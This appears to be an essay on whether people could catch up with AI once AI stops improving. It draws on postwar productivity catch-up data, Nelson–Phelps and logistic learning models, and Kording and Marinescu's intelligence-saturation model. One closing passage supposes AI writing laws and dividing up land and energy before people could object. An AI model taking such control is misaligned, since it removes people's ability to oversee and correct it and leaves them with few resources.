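In the period for which economists have good data, the technological frontier has slowed but never stopped advancing. American output per hour grew nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century before 1973 and about 1.5% a year from then until 1995. That slowdown should have made it easier for other countries to catch up.

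Western Europe's output per hour rose from 44% of the American level at the start of the postwar catch-up to 94% in 1995, according to *Why was Europe Left at the Station When America's Productivity Locomotive Departed?* Maddison's figures for a slightly different group of follower countries average 75% in 1979, so a good part of the rise probably came after the American slowdown.

But the followers slowed down too. Abramovitz found that the rank correlation between starting level and growth was −0.90 for 1960–1973, close to a perfect catch-up pattern, but only −0.13 for 1973–1979. The equations predict some of this, since followers near the frontier have less left to copy. The later period was also too short to show much about catch-up, since it lasted only six years and included two oil shocks.

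American productivity then sped up after 1995, and Europe fell back to 85% of the American level by 2003, losing nearly a fifth of what it had gained since the war. The models predict a fall, but a smaller one. If Europe had settled at 94% while the frontier grew 1.5% a year, and the frontier then sped up to 2.5%, the Nelson–Phelps formula would eventually put Europe at about 90%, growing faster than before. Instead, Europe's growth fell. *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (van Ark, O'Mahoney and Timmer, 2008) attributes this to the slower emergence of the knowledge economy in Europe, including lower investment in information technology. So Europe seems to have become less able to use the newest technology at the same time as the frontier sped up.

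The convergence of the 2000s was also partly due to slower growth in rich countries. Patel and colleagues report that average growth in rich countries fell by about half a percentage point after the mid-1990s, while it rose by a little under one point in low-income countries and by about 1.5 points in middle-income ones. By these figures, the slowdown accounts for about a third of the improvement in low-income countries' growth relative to rich countries, and about a quarter of the improvement for middle-income countries. Kremer, Willis and You give the slowdown more weight in *Converging to Convergence*.

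Even though the leader slowed and followers sped up, catch-up was slow. Patel and colleagues calculate that at the 2000–2019 pace, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its income and the level it is heading for.

A closer parallel to AI that has stopped improving is a single product that has stopped changing. Abramovitz refers to the economist Raymond Vernon's theory of the product cycle, in which the leader makes a new product first and production moves to poorer countries as the product becomes standard. Many of the countries that took over production of cotton yarn and simple electronics used methods that were no longer changing much. They relied on cheap labour, which would be much less of an advantage against AI because AI can copy itself.

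### If more intelligence stops adding to output

A gap in ability might matter less than it seems. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that the returns to intelligence run out when physical inputs are fixed. For example, better software can help a car factory waste less steel and stop less often, but once the factory runs as well as its machines allow, improving the software further adds nothing.

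They divide the economy into a physical sector with output $P$ and an intelligence sector with output $I$, which together produce

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight $\tau$ measures how much the physical sector matters, and $\rho$ measures how easily one sector can replace the other. When $\rho$ is negative, the two are complements, so each is of little use without the other, and output cannot exceed $\tau^{1/\rho}P$ however large $I$ becomes. When $\rho$ is positive, the two are substitutes and output has no such limit.

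We can apply this to a leader and a follower by giving both the same physical inputs, $P = 1$, and setting the follower's $I$ to 1. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, using Kording and Marinescu's weight of 0.2 and three of the values of $\rho$ that they try.

| Leader's advantage in intelligence | $\rho = -0.67$ (their baseline) | $\rho = -0.1$ | $\rho = 0.25$ |
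|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 times | 9 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 163 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11 | About 10 million | Unlimited |

In the baseline, a leader with a thousand times the follower's intelligence produces only ten times as much. If the follower then raised its intelligence a hundredfold, it would produce more than four fifths of the leader's output with a tenth of the leader's intelligence. People could therefore nearly match AI's output while still understanding far less.

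The result depends almost entirely on $\rho$, which nobody has measured for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu take their baseline from the substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing, because they think capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligent one. They chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in wages. At $\rho = -0.1$, output still has a limit in principle, but one so high that it hardly matters.

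They also offer evidence from the past. The highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people who earn just less than they do. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, although computing power was doubling roughly every two years. An American survey from late 2024 found that generative AI saved its users 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers.

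None of this tests superhuman intelligence. Human ability varies within a narrow range, and top salaries depend on luck and family as well as talent. The survey covers AI systems that are now two years old, and firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. The slow growth from computers is the strongest of these points, because it followed a very large increase in computing power.

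A more basic objection is that physical inputs would not stay fixed. Intelligence can design better machines and find new sources of energy. A kilogram of uranium was nearly worthless until physicists discovered fission. Kording and Marinescu reply in part that physical things get cheaper slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than 100,000 dollars in 1995 to about 20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. But people designed those robots. If AI speeds up the growth of $P$, the limit on output rises with it.

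Saturation also matters less in a contest. Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, yet the best engines easily beat the best humans. In war, finance or politics, a small advantage can decide who wins even when extra intelligence adds little to what either side produces.

If Kording and Marinescu are right, abundant AI would become cheap and most income would go to whoever supplies the scarce physical inputs. In their baseline, the physical sector receives 20% of income when intelligence and physical inputs are equally abundant, and 96% when intelligence is a thousand times as abundant. People could then do well without catching up, because their physical labour would be scarce, unless robots could replace it. Kording and Marinescu accept that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour, but they think this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments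 may regulate them.

### Would the frontier stop, and what could people lose while waiting?

Technology cannot keep growing forever because the energy and matter within reach are finite, so the frontier must eventually slow. Nobody knows how far away the limit is, but fast AI progress would reach it sooner. If the limit were, for illustration, a million times above today's level, a frontier growing 2% a year would reach it in about 690 years, and one growing 20% a year would reach it in about 70.

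There is little sign yet that AI will stop improving. Research gets harder over time, and Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that each researcher's contribution falls by 8 to 10% a year. At 8%, research effort has to double about every nine years to keep the frontier moving at the same speed. The thinking done by AI is growing far faster than that, so the frontier will probably speed up before it slows. A deliberate halt could come long before AI matures, but it would have to last decades or centuries to give people the catch-up times in the first table.

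People would also start catching up from further back. For example, a follower could start at half the frontier's level and learn at 4% a year while the frontier grows 20% a year for 70 years and then stops. In the Nelson–Phelps version, the follower is at one sixth of the frontier's level when the frontier stops and reaches 90% about 53 years later. In the logistic version, the follower has fallen to less than 0.001% of the frontier's level by then and needs another 350 years to reach 90%.

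These calculations keep the learning rate constant, which may be too optimistic. Abramovitz notes that an industry finds it harder to keep up with the frontier when its own growth slows, and harder still when it shrinks. If AI did most skilled work, fewer people would practise the skills they needed to learn more. Suppose the learning rate starts at 4% and falls by 1% of its current value each year. In the logistic version, a follower that starts at 0.1% of a frontier that has stopped moving never gets beyond about 5% of it, even though nothing limits what its people could understand. In the Nelson–Phelps version, the follower still reaches 90%, but after 86 years instead of 58. Schools that kept teaching these skills for their own sake could prevent much of this loss.

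Some losses would remain after people caught up. Bostrom's paper on existential risk includes the possibility that humanity reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed way. AI might write the laws and divide up land and energy long before people understood enough to object. By Kording and Marinescu's reasoning, income would come from those physical inputs once intelligence was abundant. People who caught up after two centuries would know everything AI knew, but they might own little land or energy to use that knowledge on.
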